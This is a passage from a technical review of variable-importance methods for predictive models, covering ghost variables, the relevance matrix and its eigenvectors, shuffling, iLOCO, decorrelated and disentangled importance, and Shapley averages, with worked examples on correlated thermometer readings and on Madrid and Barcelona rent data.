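The entry is negative even though the two inputs have a strong positive correlation, because each thermometer's ghost is predicted from the other's reading. When X2 is higher than its ghost, X3 is usually lower than its ghost, so one change is positive and the other negative. The changes can have the same sign when both readings are extreme, but this happens in only about 10% of rows. For example, if both readings are 2.0, both ghosts are 1.9 and both changes are +0.1.

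The usual definition of a partial correlation avoids this reversal by predicting each of the two variables from the remaining inputs without its partner, whereas a ghost includes the partner. *Non-asymptotic Estimation of Sparse Partial Correlation via Joint Partial Regression* (Erickson and Rydén, 2025) states the general rule that the partial correlation is minus the correlation between the residuals of the two full regressions. The proof is essentially the calculation above. Removing the linear effect of the remaining inputs leaves two variables with correlation ρ, and the residuals from regressing each on the other have correlation −ρ(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) = −ρ.

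The inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix gives the same numbers without any regressions. According to *Partial Correlation Estimation by Joint Sparse Regression Models* (2008), the covariance of two such residuals is the corresponding off-diagonal entry of the inverse, divided by the product of the two corresponding diagonal entries. In the running example, the diagonal entries for X2 and X3 are both 10.26 and the entry between them is −9.74, which again gives −0.093. For a linear predictor, one matrix inversion followed by multiplication by the coefficients therefore gives the whole of V.

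### The sign depends on the coefficients

Delicado and Peña also turn the theorem around, to recover the partial correlation from the matrix:

ρ_jk = −V_jk / √(V_jj · V_kk)

This is correct only if the two coefficients have the same sign, because the square root discards the signs. Take the predictor f = x2 − x3, the difference between the two thermometer readings. The change for X3 is now reversed, so the entry is +0.0926 and the formula returns −0.95 instead of 0.95. Multiplying by the sign of β_j·β_k corrects it. A neural network or a forest may have no single sign to use, because its response to a variable may rise in one region and fall in another. An analyst can also compute the partial correlation from the inputs alone.

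### Reading the eigenvalues and eigenvectors

With many variables, there are too many pairs to inspect one by one, so Delicado and Peña summarise V by its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a set of weights, one per variable, whose squares sum to 1. Multiplying each column of A by its weight and adding the columns gives a combined prediction change for every row. The eigenvalue is the average square of these combined changes. The first eigenvector maximises this average, and each later one maximises it among sets of weights orthogonal to the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the ghost scores.

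| Eigenvalue, exact | Eigenvalue, published matrix | Weights on X1, X2, X3 (exact) | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.926 | 1, 0, 0 | X1 |
| 0.190 | 0.190 | 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1.38·(X2 − X3) |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.035·(X2 + X3) |

One eigenvector involves only X1, so X1's effect is separate from the others'. The other two eigenvectors combine X2 and X3. The third eigenvalue is tiny, which means the changes in the predictions from substituting each of these two variables nearly cancel when added.

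A near-zero eigenvalue can also come from a variable the predictor doesn't use, since its column in A is all zeros. If the weights fall on a single variable, that variable is irrelevant. If they spread over several variables with positive ghost scores, those variables can substitute for one another.

Eigenvectors are unreliable when eigenvalues are close together. If the coefficient of X1 were 0.436 instead of 1, its ghost score would be 0.190, the same as the second eigenvalue. Any mixture of the two eigenvectors would then also be an eigenvector, and one estimated from a sample could have weights on all three variables even though X1 has no link to the others.

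As a group of correlated inputs grows, the off-diagonal entries for individual pairs shrink, so the small eigenvalues matter more. Suppose every input in a group has coefficient 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with each of the others. The partial correlation between any two of them falls quickly as the group grows, because the other inputs already explain what the two share.

| Inputs in the group | Partial correlation of any two | Smallest eigenvalue, as a share of one ghost score |
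|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

With 1,000 test rows, the estimate of a partial correlation that is truly zero is typically off by about 0.03. In the group of 50, the partial correlation between any two inputs is smaller than this sampling error, but the smallest eigenvalue still reveals the group as a whole.

Erickson and Rydén warn that inverting a sample covariance matrix gives poor estimates of partial correlations unless the sample is extremely large, because the number of pairs of variables grows with the square of the number of variables. They use the lasso instead. If the ghost variables are estimated with the lasso, the relevance matrix V matches the partial correlations only approximately.

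### The shuffled version

The same construction works with shuffled values in place of ghosts. For a linear predictor, Delicado and Peña give the entries as approximately

2 · β_j · β_k · Cov(X_j, X_k)

so the shuffled matrix contains ordinary correlations where the ghost matrix contains partial ones. It also has the opposite sign. The entry for X2 and X3 is positive, because a row with two high readings usually loses from either shuffle.

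An example with a third sensor shows the difference between the two kinds of correlation. Let X4 measure the room's temperature exactly, with variance 1, and let X2 and X3 each equal X4 plus an independent error with variance 0.1. The predictor is x2 + x3 + x4. X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.91, and the shuffled matrix has about equal entries for all three pairs. In the ghost matrix, the entry for X2 and X3 is exactly 0, because only their independent errors remain once X4 is known. Each has an entry of −0.048 with X4. Two variables can therefore have a zero entry in the ghost matrix even when they carry much of the same information, if they share it through a third variable.

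The published formula for the shuffled matrix holds only if every column is shuffled in the same random order. The entry for X2 and X3 is the average of (X2 − X2′)(X3 − X3′), where the primes mark shuffled values. Multiplying this out gives four terms. X2·X3 averages 0.95, and the two terms that pair an original value with a shuffled one each average 0. The last term, X2′·X3′, averages 0.95 if both values come from the same row, but 0 if the columns were shuffled separately. So the entry is 1.9 with a shared order and 0.95 with separate orders, while the diagonal entries are 2 in both cases.

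| Shuffling | Entry for X2 and X3 | Correlation between the two columns of A | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order for all columns | 1.90 | 0.95 | 3.90, 2, 0.10 |
| A separate order for each column | 0.95 | 0.475 | 2.95, 2, 1.05 |

Delicado and Peña report that all three eigenvalues of their shuffled matrix were far from 0, which is consistent with separate shuffles but contradicts their formula. In practice, separate shuffles remove the near-zero eigenvalue that would indicate a redundant pair.

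Conditional draws have the same problem. If an analyst draws the substitutes for X2 and X3 independently, the noise doubles the diagonal entries to 0.195 but leaves the entry between X2 and X3 at −0.0926, so the correlation between the columns is −0.475.

### Interactions between uncorrelated inputs

In a linear model, the ghost matrix only rearranges information already in the coefficients and the inputs' covariances. When the predictor is not linear, the matrix can add new information. Take f = x1·x2 with independent standard normal inputs, where, as in the earlier product example, both marginal associations are zero. Replacing either input with its ghost changes the output from x1·x2 to 0, so the two columns of A are identical and every entry of V is 1.

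The ghost scores, 1 and 1, are the same as for f = x1 + x2, where the two columns are unrelated and the off-diagonal entry is 0. If the inputs are independent and the predictor is x1 + x2 + c·x1·x2, the off-diagonal entry is c², the variance that the interaction contributes.

These results require the columns of A to average zero. For f = x1² + x2² with independent standard normal inputs, the columns are x1² and x2². They are never negative and their product averages 1, even though the predictor is a plain sum and the inputs have no joint effect. Delicado and Peña note that V is a covariance matrix only if each substitution leaves the average prediction unchanged, and here each substitution lowers it by 1.

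Subtracting each column's mean before multiplying fixes this. The off-diagonal entry becomes 0, as it should, and the diagonal falls from 3 to the refitting score of 2, the same correction that the signed average gave for f = Z². Centring changes neither the product example, where x1·x2 already averages 0, nor the linear example, where least-squares ghosts with an intercept preserve the average. Peña and Yohai also left their influence matrix uncentred, which makes more sense for data points, because a shift of the whole fit is part of a point's influence.

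The sign of an off-diagonal entry does not show whether the entry comes from an interaction or a correlation. A positive entry can come from an interaction, as in x1·x2, or from two correlated inputs with opposite coefficients, as in x2 − x3. An interaction can also produce a negative entry. If the inputs of f = x1·x2 have correlation ρ, the entry is (1 − ρ²)(1 − 2ρ²), which is negative once ρ exceeds 0.71. Interpreting the sign therefore also requires the correlations of the inputs.

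### Overlap and joint effect

Peña and Yohai searched for groups by summing the entries of a block of their matrix, which approximates the effect of deleting the whole group. They justified this approximation for groups that are small relative to the sample. In the phone data, the individual Cook's statistics of the six outliers limit the approximation to at most about 2.9, while the true value is 6.74, but it still identifies the right points.

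For ghosts the sum can be wrong by a much larger factor. The four entries for X2 and X3 add up to 0.0975 + 0.0975 − 2 × 0.0926 = 0.00975. This is the prediction change when we replace both variables with their single-variable ghosts at once, so that x2 becomes 0.95·x3 and x3 becomes 0.95·x2. The two thermometers swap readings, with a 5% shrinkage, so the sum that the predictor uses hardly changes. Losing both readings raises the error by 3.9, 400 times as much. For f = x2 − x3 the block is instead an overestimate, adding up to 0.38 when losing both variables raises the error by only 0.1.

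All entries in the block also approach zero as the two inputs become copies of each other. The table shows this for f = x1 + x2 + x3 at different correlations between X2 and X3.

| Correlation of X2 and X3 | Ghost score of each | Entry for the pair | Rise in error if both are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.375 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | −0.0926 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | −0.0197 | 3.98 |
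| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The entry is largest in absolute value at a correlation of 0.58 and shrinks as the correlation rises further, so the most redundant pairs are among the hardest to see in V. Dividing each entry by the square root of the product of the two ghost scores helps, because the ratio approaches −1 as the correlation approaches 1, but for exact copies the ratio is 0/0. Software that plots only the largest eigenvalues would omit highly redundant pairs.

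The iLOCO score (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) does remove both variables. It is the sum of the two variables' individual refitting scores minus the refitting score of the pair. In the running example this is 0.0975 + 0.0975 − 3.9 = −3.7, and it approaches −4 as the inputs become copies of each other. Computing it for all pairs of 16 inputs requires 137 fits of the predictor, whereas V requires one. Little and colleagues avoid most of this computation by training many small models on random subsets of rows and columns, but this only works if the predictor is itself an ensemble of that kind. They also supply confidence intervals.

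Little and colleagues interpret a positive iLOCO as a sign of an important interaction and a negative one as a sign of an important correlated pair. This reading can also fail when the features are correlated. For f = x2 − x3, where x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.95, iLOCO is 0.195 − 0.1 = +0.095, although f has no interaction.

The effects of an interaction and a correlation can also cancel. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Each input alone explains half of the variance of Y and the two together explain all of it, exactly as for two independent inputs that simply add up. With only two inputs, iLOCO equals the quantity that König and colleagues compute, which is 0 here. The relevance matrix has an entry of 1.875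 for this pair, but if the coefficient of the product were 1 instead of √6, the entry would be exactly 0 even though the inputs still interact.

| Predictor | Correlation of the inputs | Ghost score of each | Off-diagonal entry, centred | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.95 | 0.0975 | −0.093 | −3.7 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.093 | 0.095 |
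| x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.25 |
| x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.875 | 0 |

König and colleagues separate the two influences by fitting the best predictor that is a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2. The pure interaction is whatever this predictor cannot reproduce. In their example, the interaction adds 2.7 to the variance that the inputs explain together, and the overlap between the additive parts subtracts 2.7. Their method describes the best possible predictor of Y, not a particular fitted model. It needs another additive fit for every pair or grouping of variables the analyst wants to examine.

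## What has the relevance matrix shown that single scores missed?

The relevance matrix V is meant for models with many inputs. With only three, an analyst can see the link between X2 and X3 without it. Delicado and Peña tried the matrix on simulated data with up to 200 inputs and on a neural network that predicts rents. In their clearest case, one eigenvector identified 45 correlated inputs that had about the same ghost scores as 50 unrelated ones. The other cases are weaker evidence, mostly because the correlations among the inputs already show the same groups.

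### A group of 45 among 100 inputs

The clearest case is a linear model with 100 normal inputs and noise of variance 1. The inputs form three groups that are independent of one another. The table gives exact values for the true function.

| Inputs | Coefficient | Variance | Correlation within the group | Ghost score of each | Shuffling score of each | Rise in error if the whole group is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
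| X1 to X5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| X6 to X50 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.00 | 1,926 |
| X51 to X100 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 2 |

The researchers chose these settings to give the second and third groups similar ghost scores. They simulated 1,000 training rows and 500 test rows, fitted the model by least squares, scored every input and repeated this 100 times. LOCO and ghost variables gave nearly the same ranking, with X1 to X5 first. Shuffling gave a different ranking, as expected from the table, because it scores each of the 45 correlated inputs four times as high as X1.

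Knockoffs ranked X1 to X5 first but reversed the order of the other two groups. With the true covariances, the knockoff scores would be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08, in the same order as the ghost scores, so the reversal probably comes from errors in estimating the covariances of 100 inputs. LOCO took 1,327 seconds, ghost variables 220, knockoffs 54 and shuffling 36.

None of these rankings shows that X6 to X50 belong together, but the matrix V, computed for one simulated data set, does. For the true function, the eigenvalues of V are 0.25 (five times), 0.052 (44 times), 0.040 (50 times) and 0.00006 (once). The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives equal weight to the 45 correlated inputs and none to the rest. This eigenvalue is tiny because the ghost of each correlated input is almost exactly the average of the other 44. Replacing an input with its ghost therefore changes the prediction by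 the difference between the input and that average, and these differences cancel when added over the group.

To choose which of the 100 eigenvectors to inspect, the researchers used a boxplot to find unusually large steps between consecutive eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. This gave nine eigenvectors, the seven with the largest eigenvalues and the two with the smallest. The first five matched X1 to X5, and the last identified X6 to X50. The other three had no clear meaning. The eigenvalues in the middle could not separate the second group from the third, because 0.052 and 0.040 are too close to tell apart with 500 test rows.

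The last eigenvector identifies the members of the group but does not measure how much the group matters. Losing all 45 inputs would raise the error by 99.8% of the variance of Y, yet the group has the smallest eigenvalue, and each member's ghost score is a fifth of X1's. The researchers conclude that the individual measures missed the group. This is true of the ghost and refitting scores, but not of marginal correlation with Y, which is 0.97 for each of the 45 inputs and 0.01 for each of X1 to X5.

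### A real pair and a false group

The second example uses the ten-variable linear model from the shuffling experiments, with a correlation of about 0.9 between X1 and X2. The researchers fitted a neural network with one hidden layer, which explained about 99% of the variance, and computed V from its predictions. The table compares the eigenvectors they found with the eigenvalues for the true function.

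| Eigenvector | Inputs with large weights in the network's V | Eigenvalue for the true function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X10 | 0.188 |
| 2 | X9 | 0.120 |
| 3 to 5 | X3, X4 and X5, mixed | 0.083 each |
| 6 | X8 | 0.053 |
| 7 | X1 and X2 | 0.032 |
| 8 | X7 | 0.021 |
| 9 | X1 and X2 | 0.002 |
| 10 | X6 | 0 |

X1 and X2 share two eigenvectors of the relevance matrix, and one eigenvalue is about 17 times the other. The smaller eigenvalue indicates that X1 and X2 are a redundant pair, like X2 and X3 in the running example. The ghost scores only showed that X1 and X2 rank near the bottom.

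X3, X4 and X5 also share eigenvectors, although they are independent of one another. They have the same coefficient and so the same eigenvalue, which makes their eigenvectors arbitrary. The researchers warn that the weights would probably look quite different in another sample. An analyst who read only the weights would find two groups, one of them false. To tell which group is real, the analyst also has to check whether the eigenvalues differ.

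### Two blocks joined by an interaction

The true function in both examples is linear, so neither can show whether V detects an interaction. The 2019 preprint has one example that could:

Y = cos(X1) + ½cos(X2) + ½cos(X3) + ½·X2·X3 + cos(X4) + cos(X5) + noise

All five inputs are normal with variance 1. X1 and X2 form one block and X3, X4 and X5 another, with correlations of 0.95 within each block and none between them. Only the product of X2 and X3 links the two blocks. Delicado and Peña fitted an additive model with a joint term for X2 and X3 to 2,000 rows and computed V on another 1,000 rows.

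All five ghost scores were similar, but the eigenvectors of the relevance matrix V separated the two blocks of correlated inputs. The first and fourth eigenvectors involved mainly X1 and X2, and the other three involved X3, X4 and X5. Delicado and Peña count this as a success for the method. However, the blocks are a property of the inputs, and a five-by-five correlation table would also show them.

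The predictor has an interaction between X2 and X3, but it hardly appears in the relevance matrix V. For the true function, the entry for X2 and X3 is about 0.002, while the entry for X1 and X2 is −0.019. The ghost variables suppress the interaction because X1 predicts X2 well, and X4 and X5 predict X3 well. With shuffled values instead of ghost variables, the entry for X2 and X3 is 0.25, and each of the two variables has a score of 0.60.

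The first eigenvector of the preprint's shuffled matrix combined X2 and X3. Delicado and Peña give this little weight because the fitted model already contained a joint term for the two variables. But someone with a black-box predictor would not know its formula, so the shuffled matrix would have been the more informative one for them.

### Rents in Madrid and Barcelona

The only real data are the Madrid and Barcelona rental listings from the earlier comparison with F-values. The listings come from the Spanish property website Idealista. The 16 inputs include floor area, the district's price level, the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor and the type of home. The researchers trained a neural network with ten hidden units on 70% of the listings and tested it on the rest. The network explained 80% of the variance.

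Floor area had the highest ghost score, followed by district, whether the home was a detached house, city, bathrooms and the time since the listing first appeared. The table gives the leading eigenvectors of V, with each eigenvalue as a share of the sum of the ghost scores.

| Eigenvector | Share of total relevance | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | Floor area, and to a lesser extent bathrooms and bedrooms |
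| 2 | 18% | District price level |
| 3 | 10% | Detached house |
| 4 | 7% | City |

Bathrooms and bedrooms also appeared together in several later eigenvectors, and so did the city and the age of the listing. The researchers infer that each pair probably has a joint effect on the predictions. Two inputs about lifts appeared together too, but this was built into the data, because one of them is the floor number for homes without a lift and zero for homes with a lift.

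The linear model for the same rents can be used to check how much the eigenvectors add to the single scores. The ghost scores track the F-statistics here, so each input's share of the total can be calculated from the t-values in the preprint. Floor area accounts for about 56% and district for about 15%. The first two eigenvectors of V for this model account for 60% and 15%, so the first eigenvector mostly describes the ghost score of floor area alone.

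### The refitting check

In the preprint's slightly different fit of the network, shuffling and ghost variables gave sharply different results. Shuffling ranked the penthouse indicator first, then floor and bathrooms, and gave floor area a very low score. Delicado and Peña resolved the disagreement by removing inputs and retraining the network, choosing its settings again each time.

*Relevancia de variables en Redes Neuronales* (Sancho Morales, 2020), an undergraduate thesis that Delicado supervised, repeated the check with other inputs. Both checks measured the average squared change in the predictions.

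| Inputs removed | 2019 preprint | 2020 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 0.0321 | 0.0302 |
| District price level | | 0.0111 |
| Bathrooms | 0.0085 | |
| Floor | 0.0057 | |
| Penthouse | 0.0046 | |
| Lift | | 0.0042 |
| Detached house | | 0.0037 |
| Penthouse, floor and bathrooms | 0.0102 | |
| Lift and detached house | | 0.0064 |

Removing floor area changed the predictions about three times as much as removing all three inputs that shuffling ranked highest. This supports using the ghost ranking to decide which inputs could be left out of the network. However, the test favors that ranking because ghost scores, unlike shuffling scores, are designed to approximate refitting scores.

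The smaller values are hard to rank because two networks trained separately give somewhat different predictions even when the missing input is irrelevant, and this difference adds to the score. The lift's refitting score is about 0.0001 in the linear model, one fortieth of its value in the network. Some of that gap may be a real nonlinear effect, but random variation between fits probably explains much of it.

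The check also covers only the single scores. Neither study removed a group of inputs identified from V, such as bathrooms and bedrooms together, so the claim that these inputs act jointly remains untested.

### What V adds to the inputs' correlations

For a linear predictor, the off-diagonal entries of V are weighted partial correlations. The groups in the linear examples therefore come from the inputs, and an analyst could find them without running the predictor. V adds a weighting by how much the predictor uses each input.

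The 200-input simulation in the preprint shows what the weighting does. It has four independent blocks of 50 normal inputs:

| Block | Correlation within the block | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 |

Delicado and Peña clustered the inputs, using the squared entries of the relevance matrix V as similarities. Blocks 1 and 2 formed separate clusters, and the irrelevant blocks 3 and 4 merged into one. A correlation matrix of the inputs would show blocks 2 and 4 as equally tight groups, although the response depends on block 2 but not on block 4. Block 1 formed a cluster even though its inputs are independent, so a cluster in V does not prove that its members are related.

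The eigenvectors worked less well here than with 100 inputs. Two of them gave nearly constant weights to block 2, but they were numbers 179 and 180 out of 200, and they also had sizeable weights on a few irrelevant inputs. This happened because even irrelevant inputs get nonzero fitted coefficients. With 2,000 training rows, the ghost score of an irrelevant input averages about 0.0005, while the eigenvalue that marks block 2 as a group is about 0.00005. The problem didn't arise with 100 inputs because all of them affected the response.

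The rule for choosing which eigenvectors to plot also matters. For the rents, the researchers plotted only those with more than 1% of total relevance. The same rule would leave out the group of 45 inputs in the 100-input model, because its eigenvalue is about 0.001% of the total.

An analyst can get much the same weighting without the relevance matrix V by dropping the inputs with negligible ghost scores and computing partial correlations among the rest. V could do better for a nonlinear predictor, where an entry can also reflect an interaction, but the published examples offer little evidence that it does. The ten-variable network had learned a linear function, the interaction in the two-block example was barely visible in V, and the rent study did not compare V's eigenvectors with the partial correlations of the 16 inputs.

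### Later uses

The few later uses of the matrix that are easy to find come from Delicado and his students. *Rellevància de variables en models algorítmics predictius* (Rovira Tauler, 2020), another undergraduate thesis supervised by Delicado, introduces an R package called ghostvar and applies it to the same rents with other models. For a single regression tree, the first eigenvector accounted for about 80% of total relevance and represented floor area, the second accounted for about 20% and represented district, and the rest accounted for none. For a random forest, the first accounted for about 50%, although this forest predicted the rent itself rather than its logarithm.

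The thesis also includes a lasso result that cannot be right as reported. Rovira Tauler says the fitted lasso used only floor area and bathrooms, but many inputs received positive ghost scores, with bedrooms third. The 14 unused inputs should have scores of exactly zero. Either the calculation contains an error or the lasso used more inputs than stated.

Sancho Morales compared ghost scores with several other ways of interpreting the rent network but did not analyse the relevance matrix. Delicado's 2022 summer-school slides, *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning (IML)*, list the matrix among the methods that work with any predictor. No independent group appears to have tested whether the eigenvectors of V recover known groups of inputs.

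## How should variables that carry the same information be scored?

The relevance matrix can show that two inputs are linked, but it does not raise the score of either. In the running example, the thermometer readings X2 and X3 have refitting and ghost scores of only 0.0975 each, yet losing both raises the error by 3.9. An analyst who dropped every low-scoring variable would drop both thermometers and lose 80% of the variance the predictor can explain.

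One remedy is to give the two variables a single joint score. Another is to keep individual scores but divide the pair's contribution between them differently, though statisticians disagree about whether this is necessary.

### Substituting a whole group

Group substitution works like a ghost score, except that several variables change at once:

1. Choose a group of variables.
2. Predict each member from the variables outside the group.
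3. Put all the predictions in place together and run f again.
4. Average the squared change in the output.

Step 2 is the important one, because it keeps X2 and X3 from predicting each other. With both in the group, only X1 is left to predict them, and it carries no information about either. Both ghosts are 0, and the output loses X2 + X3. The score is the variance of that sum:

1 + 1 + 2ρ = 2(1 + ρ) = 3.9

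Each variable's individual score is 1 − ρ², which falls as the correlation rises, while the score of the pair increases. Calculating the pair's score takes two regressions and one run of f, and for this predictor the result matches refitting without the pair.

The hard part is choosing the groups. With 16 inputs there are 120 pairs and 65,535 possible groups. Searching for the group with the highest score does not help, because the refitting loss never falls when a variable is added to a group, so the full set of inputs always scores highest.

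Leaving one member out of the group can also make its score misleadingly low. In the three-sensor case from the discussion of the relevance matrix, X4 is the exact room temperature, X2 and X3 each add an independent error with variance 0.1 to it, and the predictor is x2 + x3 + x4. The group of all three sensors scores 9.2, but the group of X2 and X3 scores only 0.2, because both can be predicted closely from X4.

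Clustering the inputs by correlation, as in the scikit-learn example, does not always produce clear groups. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, use a design in which inputs A and B have a correlation of 0.4, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with a third input, C. With a cut-off of 0.7, the clustering rule determines whether all three form one group or C is paired with just A or B. Even for a well-chosen group, the group score gives no information about the individual members.

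### Is the discount a fault?

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose that every importance score should satisfy a "minimal axiom", under which a variable scores zero exactly when it is independent of Y given all the other variables. A variable therefore scores zero if it adds no information about Y beyond what the others provide.

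They do not insist on a discount for variables that have some exclusive information. Their example is a model of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. An analyst interested in unique contributions would want a discount on both, and a relatively higher score for the neighbourhood, which adds separate information. An analyst who wants to know which inputs are useful predictors might not want the discount.

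Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call the discount "correlation bias". In the linear model Y = βX + θZ + noise, they regard β as the natural measure of X's importance because, unlike the refitting score, it does not depend on the correlation between X and Z. They later turned this view into axioms, including that a score should not depend on how a variable relates to the other inputs and that it should equal β² in a linear model.

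In the running example, X2 has a coefficient of 1 and some variance of its own, so the minimal axiom requires only that its score is not zero. The refitting score of 0.0975 and a score of 1 both meet this requirement, so the axiom doesn't determine how large the score should be. Under Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms the score is 1, but then all three inputs tie. Their scores add up to 3, while the predictor explains a variance of 4.9. The missing 1.9 is twice the covariance between X2 and X3, which can't be attributed to either input alone.

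The disagreement is sharper when variables are exact copies. Each copy is irrelevant given the other, so both would score zero under the minimal axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, and they suggest first removing all but one of each set of duplicates. Verdinelli and Wasserman would still define the importance as β², but with an infinitely long confidence interval, since no data could separate the effects of two identical columns.

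Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A building manager deciding which thermometer to remove needs the discounted score, while an engineer who wants to know how strongly the response depends on one reading, with the other held fixed, needs the undiscounted one. Neither single-variable score shows that the pair is worth 3.9.

### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman define their score on an imaginary population in which X keeps its own distribution, the other inputs Z keep theirs, and the two are independent. Let μ(x, z) be the true regression function, and let μ₀(z) be its average over all values of X with z held fixed. Then

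decorrelated importance = average of (μ(X, Z) − μ₀(Z))² over the imaginary population

For a linear function, the decorrelated importance is β²Var(X), or 1 for each input of the running example. This is half the shuffling score, and the two are related in the same way for any function that is the sum of a part in X and a part in Z. With an interaction, the decorrelated importance and half the shuffling score can differ. For μ = x·z, with both variances 1 and a correlation of ρ, the first is 1 and the second is 1 + ρ², because shuffling starts from real rows, in which X and Z are correlated.

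Like shuffling, the method requires values of μ at combinations of inputs that never occur. Verdinelli and Wasserman report that a fully flexible estimate "can behave poorly" for this reason. Their solution is to assume that the response is linear in X, with a slope that may vary with the other inputs:

μ(x, z) = β(z)·x + h(z)

In the simplest version, the slope is constant. The analyst predicts Y and then X from the other inputs, and divides the average product of the two sets of residuals by the average squared residual of X. For X2 this is 0.0975/0.0975 = 1. The correlation no longer affects the quantity being estimated, but it makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 rows, the standard error of the slope is about 0.07 for X2 and 0.02 for X1.

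Verdinelli and Wasserman tested how often their confidence intervals contained the true decorrelated importance. They used 10,000 rows and 100 simulations per design, and estimated the unknown functions with linear models, additive models or random forests. X could include powers of the variable, which lets a linear model fit a curve.

| Response, apart from noise | Flexible estimate, forests | Varying slope, linear models | Varying slope, additive models | Varying slope, forests |
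|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X³, with Z a noisy copy of X | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 2·X·X′, importance of the pair | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| X²(X + 1.4) + 2.8Z², inputs independent | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 2X² + XZ, with Z a noisy copy of X | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The varying-slope model with additive regressions was the most reliable combination, but no combination was reliable in every design. An analyst who wants the undiscounted score should expect to make assumptions about the shape of the response.

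### Disentangled importance

A different approach is to share the 3.9 between X2 and X3. *Disentangled Feature Importance* does this by way of a set of independent variables:

1. Map the inputs X to new variables Z that are independent of one another and stay as close as possible to X.
2. Score each Z. Since they are independent, there is no correlation to discount.
3. Pass each Z's score back to the inputs, in proportion to the squared sensitivity of each input to that Z.

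If the inputs are normal with variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, the map is Z = Σ^(−1/2)X, where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. For a linear function with coefficients β, the scores are

score of Z_j = (entry j of Σ^(1/2)β)²

score of X_l = sum over j of (entry j, l of Σ^(1/2))² × score of Z_j

In the running example, the part of Σ^(1/2) for X2 and X3 has 0.81 on the diagonal and 0.586 off it, so Z2 and Z3 each score (0.81 + 0.586)² = 1.95. The squared entries, 0.656 and 0.344, add up to 1, so X2 and X3 also receive 1.95 each. X1 receives 1, and the three scores add up to 4.9, which is all the variance that the function explains. Genizi proposed this decomposition for linear models in 1993, and the new method extends it to nonlinear functions.

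Because the scores add up, an analyst can sum them into group scores without choosing the groups first. The paper's real-data example does this for 832 features in 14 biological groups, used to predict the resistance of 611 HIV-1 virus samples to the antibody VRC01. The three highest-scoring groups all concerned the antibody's binding site or the sugar molecules attached near it, and the importance was spread across five mutually correlated groups. These sums favour large groups because no feature can have a negative score.

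The main drawback is that an unused variable can receive credit. Suppose the true function is x1 + x2, so X3 has no effect, but X3 has a correlation of 0.95 with X2. The disentangled scores are 0.55 for X2 and 0.45 for X3. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this inflates the importance of irrelevant variables and leads to false discoveries. The paper on disentangled scores treats the credit as intended, since X3 does carry the signal, and warns against using the scores to select variables.

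One simulation compared the methods on a response equal to 5 times one input plus noise, with a second, unused input correlated with the first. It had ten inputs, 2,000 rows and 100 repetitions, and used random forests as the predictors. At a correlation of 0.2, all the methods scored only the used input as important. At 0.8, the used input's refitting score shrank, while its decorrelated, Shapley and disentangled scores all stayed at 16 or more. Only the Shapley and disentangled scores also assigned importance to the unused input. For the true function at this correlation, the used input scores 9 out of a possible 25 under refitting and 25 under decorrelated importance, and the disentangled scores are 17 for the used input and 8 for the unused one.

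The scores also depend on the map. As X2 and X3 become exact copies, the map above gives each of them a score approaching 2. For exact copies, the paper instead uses a single Z equal to the shared variable, which gives each copy the full 4, for a total of 8. The paper accepts this dependence and recommends reporting the chosen map along with the scores. The method suits an analyst who wants to know which measurements carry the predictive signal and does not mind that several may carry the same signal.

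### Shapley averages

The Shapley value, which Cohort Shapley applies to single rows, can also divide the explained variance of a whole data set among its variables. Let V(S) be the variance explained by the best predictor that uses only the variables in S. A variable's score is the increase in V when it is added, averaged over all orders of adding the variables.

In half of the orders X2 enters before X3 and adds 3.80. In the other half it enters after X3 and adds 0.0975. The average is 1.95, the same as its disentangled score. This is not a coincidence. For two correlated inputs in a linear model with normal inputs, both methods give X2

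β₂²(1 − ρ²/2) + ρβ₂β₃ + β₃²ρ²/2

Shapley averages fail the minimal axiom because of the last term. If f does not use X2, then β₂ is 0, but X2 still receives β₃²ρ²/2. Reyero Lobo and colleagues demonstrate this with two inputs correlated at 0.6, only one of which affects the response. Over 100 repetitions with 10,000 rows, the unused input consistently received a positive score.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also object that most of the smaller models in the Shapley average fit badly, and they see no reason why such models should affect a variable's importance. Their second objection is that the average splits credit among duplicates. If one input with coefficient β has d − 1 exact copies, each of the d columns scores β²/d, so adding enough copies makes any variable look unimportant. The group's total is still β², however, so Shapley scores are better for dividing a known total than for deciding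 whether a variable matters.

### Sharing in proportion: PRIME

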